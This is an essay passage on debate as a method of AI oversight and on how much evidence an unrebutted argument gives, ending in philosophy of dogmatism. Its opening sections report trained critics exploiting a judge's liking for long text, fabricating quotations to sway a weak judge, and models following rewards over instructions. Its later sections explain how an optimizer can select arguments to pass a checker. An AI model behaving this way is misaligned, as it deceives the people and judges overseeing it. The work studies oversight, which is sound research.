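Training a critic alongside the solver prevented most of this. The judge could still tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for truly correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the small gain because in subjects without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

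This success depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, debate training will teach the players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

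Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's answers improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its easier problems at the start, whereas Kenton and colleagues' model still had a lot to learn. The two experiments differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference prevented this exploitation in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

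The critic's behaviour depended on how well the judge could check its claims. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, the critic began to bluff, making up quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the stronger judge. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, where the judges nearly always checked for themselves, rebuttals added almost nothing, so rebuttals may matter mainly when the judge cannot check.

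Rewards affected the models' behavior more than instructions did. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the critic earned points only when the judge ruled against the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. A solver told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore its instructions, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

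Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic separately, using the right answers. It learned to recognize wrong solutions reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The judge had to assess the final answer rather than the reasoning. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number, so after the critic exposes a mistake, the judge still has the harder job of working out the answer.

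In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat debate as a learning problem and prove that a small number of judging errors can lead to a large error in what the model learns. They also find cases where adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge.

### Obfuscated arguments remain untested

Most of the flaws in these experiments were ones that a capable critic could find. A wrong program, for example, fails on some input, and a critic can name that input for the judge to check. Kenton and colleagues' separately trained critic could recognize many of the wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues note that the theory of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their format. None of these researchers set out to train a prover to build obfuscated arguments, which people learned to do in the 2020 physics debates. Good results for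 debate on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well it would cope with such arguments.

Irving thought the experiments since 2020 were too weak to detect the problem, and that researchers had therefore done too little detailed work on it. A small study can easily miss rare events. If an obfuscated argument decided one debate in fifty, the 92 judgments in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition would include about two such cases. Nobody could distinguish those from the many judgments that were wrong for other reasons.

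Barnes proposed a different kind of experiment, with well-informed and well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. It would test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not whether they do significantly better than a comparison group. Showing a small improvement takes many judgments, so each one has to be quick and shallow. To detect a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%, for example, researchers would usually want nearly 400 judgments in each group. Far fewer can establish high reliability. If judges reached the right verdict in 29 out of 29 debates, that would rule out a success rate below 90%, at 95% confidence, for debates of that kind. The dishonest debaters would need the skill and time to build the best arguments they could, including obfuscated ones.

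## How much evidence a failure to rebut provides

Researchers can count a judge's mistakes because they know the right answers, but a reader assessing a single argument knows only that they found no error despite real effort. How much this should raise the reader's confidence in the argument depends mainly on how likely the search was to find an error if there was one.

### The likelihood calculation

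Detection power, d, is the probability that a given checker would find a flaw if the argument contained one. A flawed argument therefore survives with probability 1 − d. If the checker never mistakes a correct step for an error, a correct argument always survives. A correct argument is then 1/(1 − d) times as likely to survive as a flawed one, and this number is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the reader of the historian's fifty pages begins by giving the argument a 1% chance of being correct, which means odds of 1 to 99. If d is 0.9, the ratio is 10, and the odds rise to 10 to 99, or about 9%. If d is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.05, and the probability rises only to 1.05%. Other values, and a reader who begins at 50%, give these results:

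| Detection power | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

When a reader initially gives an argument a 1% chance of being correct, failing to find a flaw raises that chance to 50% only if the reader can catch about 99% of flawed arguments.

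Real checkers also reject some correct arguments. If a checker accepts correct arguments with probability s and catches flawed ones with probability d, the likelihood ratio for an argument that survives is s/(1 − d). A reader who finds fault with half of all correct arguments must catch more than half of the flawed ones for survival to count in an argument's favour.

A result that was almost certain in advance provides little evidence. Suppose d, the chance that the reader finds a flaw if one exists, is 0.05, and the reader starts with a 1% probability that the argument is sound. The reader has about a 5% chance of finding a flaw, which would reduce that probability to zero, and about a 95% chance of finding none, which would raise it to 1.05%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average out to the original 1%. An essay on the website Read the Sequences states the general rule that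 the starting probability equals the average of the possible final probabilities, weighted by how likely each is.

### Correct arguments and true conclusions

These figures apply only to the argument, and its conclusion can be true even if the argument is wrong. For example, Heawood refuted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, but the theorem is true.

Suppose the reader thinks the historian's conclusion would have a 5% chance of being true if the argument were flawed. Before the reader checks the argument, the probability that the conclusion is true is about 6%, which is the 1% chance that the argument is correct plus 5% of the remaining 99%. If the reader checks the argument and finds no flaw, that probability rises to about 14% when d is 0.9 but stays at about 6% when d is 0.05. If the reader finds a flaw, the probability falls to 5%.

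This calculation assumes that flawed arguments survive checking equally often whether their conclusions are true or false. But a checker can sometimes refute a false conclusion directly, as Simpson did by constructing a counterexample, which is impossible when the conclusion is true. An argument's survival therefore supports its conclusion a little more than the calculation suggests.

A correct argument has a true conclusion, so a reader who gives the conclusion a 0.1% chance before checking the argument also cannot give the argument more than a 0.1% chance of being correct. Finding no flaws can therefore be enough reason to accept an argument for an ordinary conclusion, while an argument for an astonishing one may still be very probably wrong after the same check.

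### One argument chosen from many

The historian has written only one argument so far, but an optimizer writes many and presents the one most likely to succeed. Twenty drafts were enough to defeat a reader who catches 90% of flawed arguments, and more drafts can defeat a much better checker. Suppose a wrong argument has a 1% chance of passing the checker. If an honest author submits a single argument, it is 100 times as likely to survive if the claim is true as if it is false, so survival raises a 1% probability to 50%. If an optimizer tries 300 independent wrong arguments, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Survival is then nearly as likely for a false claim as for a true one. The ratio falls from 100 to about 1.05, and the probability stays close to 1%. Against this optimizer, a checker who catches 99% of wrong arguments learns about as much from survival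 as one who catches 5% of them and receives a single argument.

To keep a ratio of 10 against 300 attempts, the checker would have to miss no more than about one wrong argument in 2,800.

The 95% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 drafts are 30 different arguments in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of an argument pass or fail together, the chance that at least one gets through is 26% and the ratio is about 3.8. If every draft has to rest on the same false premise, and the checker either recognizes that premise or doesn't, 300 attempts are no better than one. The chance can also be higher than 95% if an optimizer learns from each rejection and improves its later drafts, much as the fabricated evidence in Wan and colleagues' experiment became persuasive only after rewriting.

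This kind of selection can happen without anyone intending it. If 300 amateur historians each write a mistaken book in good faith, and readers recommend only the books in which they found no flaws, a new reader will mostly come across the books whose flaws are hardest to find.

### Arguments that look too good

Honest arguments about messy subjects usually have visible loose ends, such as a date that does not fit or a step that the author admits is a guess. An optimizer can choose a version without them. Suppose that readers can see no loose ends in 20% of correct arguments in some field and in 95% of optimized wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.21, so a reader who was 50% confident that an argument was correct should drop to about 17% after seeing no loose ends. Ronald Fisher made a similar inference in 1936, when he calculated that Gregor Mendel's published results on peas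 fitted Mendel's theory more closely than chance would normally allow.

In *Theorist Toolbox*, the economist Moran Koren had Claude Opus 4.8 work on one theory problem under three procedures. A single pass by one model produced the most finished-looking result, which had no numerical checks and no second opinion. A multi-agent project with a reviewer produced the least finished-looking one, because its unproved steps were marked as such. This is evidence that polish is a poor sign of care, though it comes from one person's comparison on a single problem. The comparison looked at how much checking each result had received, not how many errors each contained, so it doesn't show that polished arguments are usually wrong.

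Koren also cites BrokenMath, a 2025 test in which researchers gave models false theorems to prove. The strongest model produced a "proof" about 29% of the time. Even if it proved every true theorem it received, the mere existence of a proof would be only about 3.4 times as likely for a true theorem as for a false one. A measured ratio of this kind can fall below one even without deliberate deception. It was about 0.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5's approval of answers to the hardest questions in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which is so close to one that the approval was almost worthless as evidence either way.

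It makes sense to distrust a polished argument only where honest work is usually untidy. A complete formal proof, for example, has no loose ends because the rules do not allow any. An optimizer that knows readers distrust polish can also add a few harmless imperfections, which would push the likelihood ratio back towards one.

### Incompatible theories that all seem proven

Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes how a reader can discover that they are bad at detecting flaws in arguments. As a young reader of pseudohistory, Alexander found Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* so convincing that rebuttals hardly seemed worth looking for. The rebuttals then seemed devastating, the replies to them seemed just as good, and this continued for several more rounds.

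Reading other unorthodox authors ended it. Their competing theories explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they could not all be true.

If at most one of those four theories is correct, Alexander missed the flaws in at least three wrong arguments and caught none. If the cases are independent, a reader with d above 0.63 would have less than a 5% chance of missing all three. If thirty incompatible theories all seemed proven, d would be below about 0.1 at the same level of confidence. A reader can apply this test without any expertise and without finding a single flaw.

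If false arguments about ancient history are exactly as convincing as true ones, Alexander is right to stick with the prior, the probability held before reading. But Alexander also talks of refusing to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right, which would mean lowering that probability to zero. A reader who starts at 1% and learns nothing from the argument should stay at 1%.

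Alexander trusts reason in most matters and reserves this response for notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields. Alexander has had the same trouble with medical theories that trace everything to some obscure chemical. Alexander also sees a drawback to ignoring arguments. People who let arguments persuade them are more likely to become Velikovskians or homeopaths, but only they can discover that some basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

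### Fossils that nobody found

Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's analysis of a slogan popular among statisticians, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Suppose an expedition looks for fossils of an animal intermediate between two living species, completes its planned digs and finds none. If the expedition is more likely to find a fossil when the animal existed than when it did not, then it is less likely to find none when the animal existed. An unsuccessful search is therefore always some evidence against the animal's existence. Sober takes the slogan to mean only that this evidence is usually weak.

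A search for a flaw works the same way, with the flaw in place of the fossil. If the reader had any chance of finding a flaw, then finding none is some evidence that there is none. (Strevens sets aside expeditions whose truck broke down on the way, and a reader who gave up on page 20 has not completed a search either.)

Strevens is more concerned with how much evidence the search provides. If the animal never existed, the expedition will certainly find no fossil of it. But the probability of finding none even though it did exist depends on where it lived, whether its remains turned to stone and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists don't agree on the probabilities involved. They agree that finding no fossil is evidence against the animal's existence, but not on how strong that evidence is. Strevens argues that agreement on the direction alone is worthless, since nobody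 can tell whether the animal never existed or the search was too small. On this reading, the slogan means that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. Finding a fossil, however, would settle the question whatever those probabilities are. Likewise, a genuine flaw defeats an argument regardless of the skill of the reader who found it.

The unknown probability in the fossil case corresponds to 1 − d. However, "worthless" seems too strong for many decisions. Suppose one reader puts d at 0.05 and another puts it at 0.9. If both start by giving the historian's argument a 1% chance of being right, they end at 1.05% and 9%, so both still conclude that it is probably wrong. If they start at 50%, they end at 51% and 91%, and their disagreement about d matters a great deal.

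Strevens aims to interpret the slogan, not defend it, and suspects that it goes a little too far. The slogan implies that a fruitless search is never scientific evidence unless it covers every possible place. Barring bugs, Lean's kernel checks every inference in a formal proof, and Freivalds' test has a known minimum chance of catching a wrong matrix product. People don't have to argue about the value of d for these methods, but nobody has an undisputed value for a weekend spent reading fifty pages of history.

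### Wykstra's condition

Philosophers of religion have debated when failing to see something is strong evidence that it is not there. William Rowe described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and dies after days of pain. Nobody can see any greater good that would justify God in allowing this. Rowe inferred that there probably is none, so God probably does not exist. Philosophers call this a "noseeum" inference, after an insect that is usually too small to see but still leaves a welt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains.

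Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, replied with a condition called CORNEA, the Condition of ReasoNable Epistemic Access. People who see nothing are entitled to claim that nothing appears to be there only if they can reasonably believe that they would probably have seen something if it were there. If God's purposes would often be beyond human understanding, people should expect not to see them whether or not they exist.

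Wykstra and Perrine give an everyday example in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*. A doctor drops a hypodermic needle, picks it up, looks at it carefully, sees no viruses and gets ready to use it. The patient should object, because the doctor would have seen no viruses even if they were there.

In terms of probability, Wykstra and Perrine's condition is that evidence strongly supports a hypothesis only if the evidence would have had a probability below 0.5 had the hypothesis been false. Here the hypothesis is that the argument has no flaw and the evidence is that the reader found none, so d, the probability that the reader would find a flaw if there were one, must be above 0.5. Wykstra and Perrine count support as strong if it moves a person from about 50% confidence to about 99%, so meeting this minimum isn't enough. A d just above 0.5 moves a reader from 50% only to about 67%, and reaching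 99% requires a d of about 0.99.

Evidence that fails the condition can still have some weight, so failing it does not mean that an argument's survival counts for nothing. Wykstra at first claimed that Rowe's observation was not even weak evidence, and later qualified this as an overreach. Wykstra and Perrine illustrate weak evidence with a poker player who glimpses that the next card is red. The chance that it is the jack of hearts doubles, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but the card is still very probably a different one. Similarly, if an honest reading of an argument raises the probability of a flawed-looking conclusion from 1% to 2%, the conclusion is still very probably false.

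Justin McBrayer objected that the condition would rule out ordinary learning from experience. In the encyclopedia's version of the objection, a child has slept through every nap at day care for three months. We can reasonably infer that the child is asleep today, but the record would be the same if the child were awake. Wykstra and Perrine reply that the condition concerns probabilities, not what would change in that one situation. A child who is awake today is more likely to be an irregular sleeper, and an irregular sleeper would probably not have such a perfect record. In the same way, an author's long record of correct proofs can support a new one that the reader cannot follow, even though the record would be the same if this proof were the first to fail. Philosophers still dispute whether the reply deals with every version of the objection.

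### The facts an argument cites

In *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA*, Paul Draper agrees with Wykstra that if people should not expect to know God's reasons, their inability to explain an evil is not strong evidence against God. But Draper points out that the evil itself may still be strong evidence. The evil and the failure to explain it are separate pieces of evidence, and Wykstra's condition weakens only the second.

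Draper illustrates this with an example that Perrine and Wykstra recount in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*. Two imaginary aliens watch life evolve on Earth. One is a theist and the other is a naturalist, who thinks that no mind guides the universe. Both know how often plants flourish and how often they perish. When animals that can feel pain appear, the naturalist expects them to do about as badly as plants. The theist is less sure, because a good God might treat such creatures differently. If the animals do as badly as the plants, the observation favours naturalism, because the naturalist predicted it more confidently. The aliens can reach this conclusion without searching for God's reasons.

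Perrine and Wykstra responded that such facts may refute a simple version of theism without counting against a more modest one that expects God's purposes to be hard to discern. According to Rhoda's (2018) review of the exchange, Draper answered that the facts count against theism in general when it is compared with naturalism. The philosopher Lara Buchak thought the outcome depended on which of two ways of revising one's beliefs suits the case.

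Draper's distinction applies to the historian's argument too. Suppose the historian cites a clay tablet from one town that lists shipments from the other, and the reader can confirm that the tablet is genuine. Such a tablet is much more likely if the towns traded than if they did not, so it supports the conclusion even if the reader has almost no chance of finding a flaw elsewhere in the fifty pages. A reader who dismisses the whole argument because they are easy to fool would be ignoring this evidence.

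Selection can weaken the evidence that facts provide, as it can with arguments. If the historian went through 1,000 objects and reported the ten that best fit the theory, the reader has to ask how likely it is that such a search would find ten that fit this well even if the towns had never traded. A prover who cites only true facts can still mislead a reader who does not know what the prover left out.

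### Where survival still counts

A reader's failure to rebut an argument provides almost no evidence that it is correct when the argument is long and informal, the subject is unfamiliar, and the source can predict the reader. In many other cases, it does provide evidence. For instance, a reader who redoes the calculations in the Jacobian counterexample has a high chance of catching a false claim, however clever the prover is.

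Random checks also protect against selection, which helps an optimizer only to the extent that it can predict the checker or try again. An optimizer can prepare 300 wrong matrix products, but it gains nothing by choosing among them in advance, because the checker has not yet flipped the coins that determine which would pass Freivalds' test. Even if the checker tested all 300, with 20 trials each, the chance that any of them passed would be below 0.03%. Nine more trials for each product would more than make up for the extra attempts.

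False claims may be harder to argue for, even in ordinary prose. A wrong account of the Bronze Age has to be made to fit every record the reader might look up, while a true account already fits the accurate ones. Suppose an optimizer can find an argument that the reader will accept for 95% of true conclusions and 60% of false ones. The reader is then about 1.6 times as likely to accept the argument if its conclusion is true. Accepting it should raise the reader's confidence in the conclusion from 50% to 61%, which might change a decision, or from 1% to 1.6%, which probably would not.

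Experiments with weaker judges give mixed evidence on how large the truth's advantage is. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but those judges heard both sides. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, some people heard only a consultant, and for them one persuasive case on a little-known subject provided almost no evidence that its conclusion was true, as Alexander's view would predict.

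### Estimating detection power

Wykstra and Perrine distinguish between whether a search would have found something and whether the searcher has good reason to believe it would have. A reader may not know that their detection power is high, or may be very confident when it is low. To estimate their detection power, the reader would need to know how often they catch flaws of the kind this source produces, in arguments of this length and on this subject.

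Ordinary experience is a poor guide to how often readers catch flaws, because they remember the flaws they caught and never learn about many of those they missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar mistake, in which a gardener who has grown only habaneros draws conclusions about all hot peppers. A reader who has found many errors in newspaper columns has little basis for predicting how well they would find errors in an optimizer's arguments. Better estimates come from testing readers on arguments that somebody knows to be sound or flawed, such as papers with planted errors, or on sets of incompatible arguments like Alexander's.

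A weak checker is especially likely to misjudge d, because finding a flaw often takes the same knowledge as realizing that such flaws exist. A reader who has never heard that later digging can carry pottery into an older layer of soil will not wonder whether it happened here. That reader can check everything they think needs checking and believe they were thorough. Persuasive writing makes this worse by removing the reasons to look, as Velikovsky's book did for Alexander.

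Rereading can create false confidence too. Suppose that in half of all flawed arguments, a reader has a 90% chance of catching the flaw at each reading, and that in the other half the reader can never see it. The first reading has a detection power of 0.45 and gives a ratio of about 1.8. Ten readings raise the ratio only to 2, although a reader who wrongly treated them as independent would calculate a ratio of nearly 400. Perrine and Wykstra, as reported in the encyclopedia, make a related point about evidence of a single type. The daily rising and setting of the sun counts against the theory that the Earth goes round the sun with one side always facing it, but further sunrises provide no evidence against the theory that the Earth also spins. Similarly, the first careful reading of an argument makes an obvious flaw unlikely, but further readings of the same kind provide no evidence against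 hidden ones.

A reader who is unsure of d, the chance of finding a flaw if there is one, should average the chances of missing a flaw, not the likelihood ratios. If d is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.05, the average chance of a miss is 52.5%, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.9. Averaging the two ratios, 10 and 1.05, would wrongly give about 5.5. Finding no flaw is also evidence about d. If the reader began by giving the argument a 1% chance of being correct, finding no flaw should raise that chance only to about 1.9%, but it should raise the probability that d is 0.05 from 50% to about 90%.

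The best next step may then be to investigate the search itself. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, makes a similar argument about the study of the ancient Earth. Scientists in that field appeal to missing evidence even though they had no strong expectation of finding any, and Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. A reader who finds no flaw can do the same by asking what kinds of error they would have missed, then looking for someone who would catch those errors.

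Even a modest suspicion that someone chose the argument for this particular checker removes most of the value of an otherwise excellent check. Suppose a checker misses 1% of honest authors' wrong arguments, but an optimizer can get a wrong argument past the same checker 95% of the time. If one wrong argument in ten comes from such an optimizer, the checker misses about 10% of wrong arguments overall, and the ratio falls from 100 to less than 10.

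Other people's failures to find a flaw can add to the evidence from the reader's own, but their number alone doesn't show how much. Several groups of readers, for example, failed to expose Voevodsky's false lemma. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén considers how likely it is that a well-supported scientific theory has an equally good rival that nobody has thought of. He argues that this depends on such things as the structure of the scientific community and how much time has passed. For an argument that has stood for years, the reader would similarly want to know how many people examined it closely, whether they worked independently and whether any of them would have gained from finding a mistake.

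## Whether one may keep a belief against an argument one cannot fault

In the fifth century BC, the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea argued that nothing can move. To cross a room, a walker must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. Zeno's argument concludes that nobody can cross a room, because nobody can finish an endless series of tasks. People who could not say what was wrong with this argument still knew that they could cross rooms. Mathematicians did not give a rigorous account of endless sums until the nineteenth century. On that account, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals 1, but philosophers still disagree about whether this fully answers Zeno.

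An argument is apparently flawless to someone who, after real effort, finds each step compelling and cannot point to an error. Failing to find an error is often weak evidence that an argument is correct, so it seems reasonable to keep believing that things move despite an apparently flawless argument that nothing does. It is less clear that people may keep their beliefs in the same way on disputed matters such as religion, vaccines or the Early Bronze Age, where the belief under attack might well be false.

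### Following the argument

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl describes a demanding standard of open-mindedness, which he calls Platonic. He takes it from Plato's dialogues, where speakers insist that one must either refute a claim or accept it. By this standard, people are open-minded towards an argument only if they are willing to become significantly less confident in their own view when they have spent significant time on the argument, find its steps compelling and cannot locate a flaw. They don't have to accept the conclusion outright.

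A person can be unbiased and still closed-minded, as a dispute about the killing of President Kennedy shows. A conspiracy theorist reasons that Lee Harvey Oswald's rifle took 2.3 seconds to reload and fire, so three shots took 6.9 seconds, longer than the 5.6 seconds in the official account. A critic replies that the time is measured from the first shot, so the three shots required only two reloads, or 4.6 seconds. Suppose the theorist listens carefully, has no stake in the matter, finds the reply compelling and cannot answer it, but still refuses to change their mind. Fantl counts this as closed-minded, and the theorist is also wrong. But Fantl argues that the same kind of closed-mindedness is sometimes right.

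### Three steps to holding firm

The argument for this has three steps:

1. People can know that a disputed claim is true even after meeting an apparently flawless argument against it.
2. People who know a fact should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason to do.
3. That an argument is misleading, meaning that its conclusion is false, is normally a decisive reason not to lose confidence because of it.

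Anyone who knows that a claim is true can infer that every argument against it is misleading. People who still know the claim after hearing such an argument should therefore be no less confident in the claim than before.

In an easy case, a murderer learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer can't explain the fingerprints, but remembers the crime and so still knows who committed it. The harder cases are arguments that would persuade many people who had the same evidence as the believer. Fantl thinks knowledge can survive these too, and borrows a point from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Someone who can't fault an argument must conclude either that it is right or that they aren't good enough to see the flaw, and it can be modest to conclude the second. People who know that vaccines don't cause autism usually also know that clever people have written long arguments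 that vaccines do, so they learn little new by coming across one.

For the second step, Fantl uses Bernard Williams's example of a glass that contains petrol instead of gin. A guest may reasonably drink it if he doesn't know this, but should refuse if he does. In Jessica Brown's counterexample, a surgeon knows that a patient's left kidney has to come out but should still check the records before operating. Fantl answers that knowledge at least entitles people to use a fact in their reasoning, and that it is absurd for a shipowner to think, "It's seaworthy and I'd better check whether it's seaworthy." If the surgeon ought to check, either the fact about the kidney was not a decisive reason to operate at once or the surgeon did not know it. Fantl grants that higher stakes may raise the amount of support that knowledge requires.

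This defends the second step but weakens the first. Surgeons who are 99.9% sure which kidney to remove can expect to take out a healthy one about once in a thousand operations, and a check takes a minute. If being 99.9% sure is not enough for knowledge here, it may also not be enough for people deciding on a vaccine or a war. Fantl's rule would then protect few of the beliefs that matter most.

The third step has exceptions, such as when someone is threatened with death unless misleading arguments persuade them. It also doesn't forbid reading the argument. Someone can study Zeno's arguments against motion for years out of interest without ever doubting that things move.

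### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl's conclusion resembles a well-known paradox, which Gilbert Harman published in 1973 and credited to Saul Kripke. Suppose a librarian knows that Tom stole a book. Any evidence that Tom is innocent is misleading, because it supports something false, and people should disregard evidence they know to be misleading. It follows that the librarian may decide today to disregard whatever turns up in Tom's favour, even a video of someone else taking the book. But knowing an ordinary fact surely does not entitle anyone to do that.

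Harman answered that new evidence can change what a person knows. After watching the video, the librarian no longer knows that Tom is guilty, and so no longer knows that the video is misleading. Fantl accepts this. If large numbers of respected historians testified that George Washington was not the first American president, people would stop knowing that he was, and should then become less confident. Before the testimony, however, they do know it, and under Fantl's rule they should be unwilling to let such testimony move them. Fantl says that they should no longer be unwilling once the testimony arrives. A reviewer of the book objected that people who follow the rule could change the channel before the historians speak.

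*The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (Simpson 2024) explains Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's 2014 argument that Harman's answer does not deal with weak evidence. Suppose that knowledge requires a probability of at least 99%, and that the librarian is 99.5% sure of Tom's guilt. A witness with poor eyesight reports seeing someone else take the book, and such a report is 1.5 times as likely if Tom is innocent as if he is guilty. The librarian should now be slightly less sure, at about 99.25%, but still knows that Tom did it and so still knows that the report is misleading. A second independent report of the same strength would lower the probability to about 98.9%, and the librarian would no longer know. But a librarian who disregarded the first report as misleading would still be 99.5% sure, and could disregard every later report for the same reason.

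Entitlement is Lasonen-Aarnio's name for the principle that people may disregard evidence they know to be misleading. She concluded that philosophers must either give up the principle or accept dogmatism. Fantl keeps Entitlement and accepts dogmatism. That fits poorly with Fantl's own calculation of how knowledge survives, which allows the probability of a belief to fall a little as long as it stays high enough. The calculation supports keeping the belief, but not keeping exactly the same confidence in it. The example of the hundred witnesses shows why this difference matters.

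Several philosophers have tried to avoid or soften this choice. *Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle* (2016) rejects Entitlement, arguing that evidence can remain good evidence even for someone who knows that it is misleading. Baumann (2013), in *Knowledge And Dogmatism*, argues that knowledge never entitles a person to ignore evidence. Simpson keeps Entitlement and rejects an earlier step. For example, Elena knows from her teacher that she has an exam tomorrow, but she realizes that she could not reasonably dismiss a reliable friend's report that the exam was off. She therefore knows about the exam but cannot conclude that all evidence against it would be misleading. If Simpson is right, Fantl's inference from knowing a claim to knowing that every argument against it is misleading also fails.

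Even if Harman is right, the librarian might intend now to disregard later evidence. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, answers with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay a fortune to anyone who intends, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day, whether or not they then drink it. Once they have the money, they will have no reason to drink, and people cannot rationally intend to do what they know will be irrational. In the same way, the librarian can't rationally intend to ignore a video that it will be irrational to ignore. This seems to count against refusing in advance to listen to the historians. Veber treats the paradox as a question about how to guide inquiry and recommends following the argument wherever it leads, which is close to the Platonic standard.

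### Why a novice may hold firmer than an expert

Fantl also claims that lacking expertise can make it easier to keep knowledge. Novices expect to miss the flaws in technical arguments, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. It is stronger evidence for experts, who expect to find the flaws. Experts are still not worse off overall, because they can find the flaws in nearly all the arguments that novices have to dismiss without an answer.

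The claim applies only if the novice's belief rests on something the novice can judge. Many people cannot assess climate data but can assess the testimony of climate scientists who agree with one another. If a dissenter presents a statistical argument against global warming, these people can keep their belief without following the statistics. The claim does not explain why people may dismiss a trick proof that 2 = 1, because such proofs use school algebra that many readers know well. Fantl acknowledges this about similar proofs. The most likely reason people may dismiss the proof is that the evidence against its conclusion is overwhelming.

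Fantl considers a possible counterexample inspired by Todd Dilling. A surgeon tells an injured worker that a bone in the wrist is broken. In the company doctor's office, the worker notices the X-ray, with a note saying that no fracture is visible, and can't see one either. The worker has no skill in reading X-rays, but should clearly become less confident that the bone is broken. Fantl's explanation is that if the bone is broken, it is surprising that such an X-ray exists, even though it is not surprising that the worker can't find fault with it. If the worker had been certain that the company doctor would produce such evidence whether or not the bone was broken, the X-ray should not have changed the worker's confidence.

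People can expect to find persuasive arguments on both sides of a public controversy, so one more is weak evidence for its conclusion. So is an argument from an optimizer that would have written an equally persuasive case for either answer. But a reader who, like the worker, doesn't expect an argument this good for a false conclusion should take its existence seriously as evidence, even if they can't judge its steps.

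### Ballantyne's objections

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne agrees that people can sometimes dismiss an argument without finding its flaw. For example, a reader can dismiss an article in which scientists paid by the tobacco industry deny that smoking causes cancer. But Ballantyne thinks the reader is justified by knowing that experts agree on the danger and that the scientists have a motive to deny it, not by being a novice.

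Fantl thinks the feeling that something is obvious can sometimes give people knowledge, for instance that psychic powers don't exist. One of Ballantyne's objections is that such a feeling is reliable only if it has been trained on enough of the relevant facts, which an amateur hasn't met. Fantl answers that nobody needs training in moral philosophy to know that certain acts are horribly wrong. He adds that laypeople have strong support for many other beliefs, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun and that chlorophyll makes plants green. The moral example is a good one, but it doesn't show that a feeling can settle a question about statistics. The other two examples favour Ballantyne, since most people know these facts only because experts discovered them and passed them on.

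Ballantyne also imagines an amateur who reflects that an expert would have to reconsider the belief after finding the same argument flawless. The amateur can keep the belief only because they never did the work of becoming an expert, which seems a poor reason for confidence. Fantl replies that the amateur can equally say that the argument was always going to look good to someone who doesn't understand the subject, and that an expert would presumably find the flaw. Fantl's reply is stronger. If the amateur gives the argument a 1% chance of being correct, and experts catch 99% of flawed arguments, the amateur should put the probability that an expert would find a flaw at about 98%. That estimate no longer holds if the amateur learns that experts have tried and failed to find one, and Fantl concedes that the amateur may then no longer know that the belief is true.

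A third case concerns evidence that people know they haven't seen. Fantl recounts Ballantyne's example of someone who formed careful views on government spending and economic growth fifteen years ago, then stopped following the subject. The old reasons still seem right, but a quick search turns up hundreds of newer articles, some of which challenge them. Ballantyne thinks the person's belief is no longer rational, and that beliefs on controversial matters rarely survive such a discovery. Fantl thinks they survive more often, and points out that unread books by Holocaust deniers don't threaten our knowledge of the Holocaust. Both may be right about their own examples. Our knowledge of the Holocaust rests on records and testimony and doesn't depend on refuting each new denier, whereas the old views on spending came from an economic literature that has since changed.

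### When the protected belief is false

Fantl's rule applies only to people who know that they are right, and people who are mistaken often think they know. Someone who denies global warming may be sure that it isn't happening, infer that the evidence for it is misleading, and disregard that evidence. Fantl answers that people can misapply any true conditional. "If a gun is loaded, you should not shoot" is true even though people sometimes mistake a loaded gun for an unloaded one. Fantl adds that the rule was never meant as complete advice, since it includes no way to tell when one has knowledge.

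The comparison with the gun is incomplete, because people who think a gun is unloaded can open it and look, while those who follow Fantl's rule about arguments give up one of the main ways to discover that they don't know what they think they know. Some of them will have excellent evidence that is misleading. Fantl describes the extreme case, in which an evil demon deceives someone into believing that they have a hand. The victim will ignore a correct proof that they have no hand, and on Fantl's view will be right to do so, although this prevents them from reaching the truth. Voevodsky was in a similar position when he stayed sure of his false theorem for about fifteen years after the counterexample appeared.

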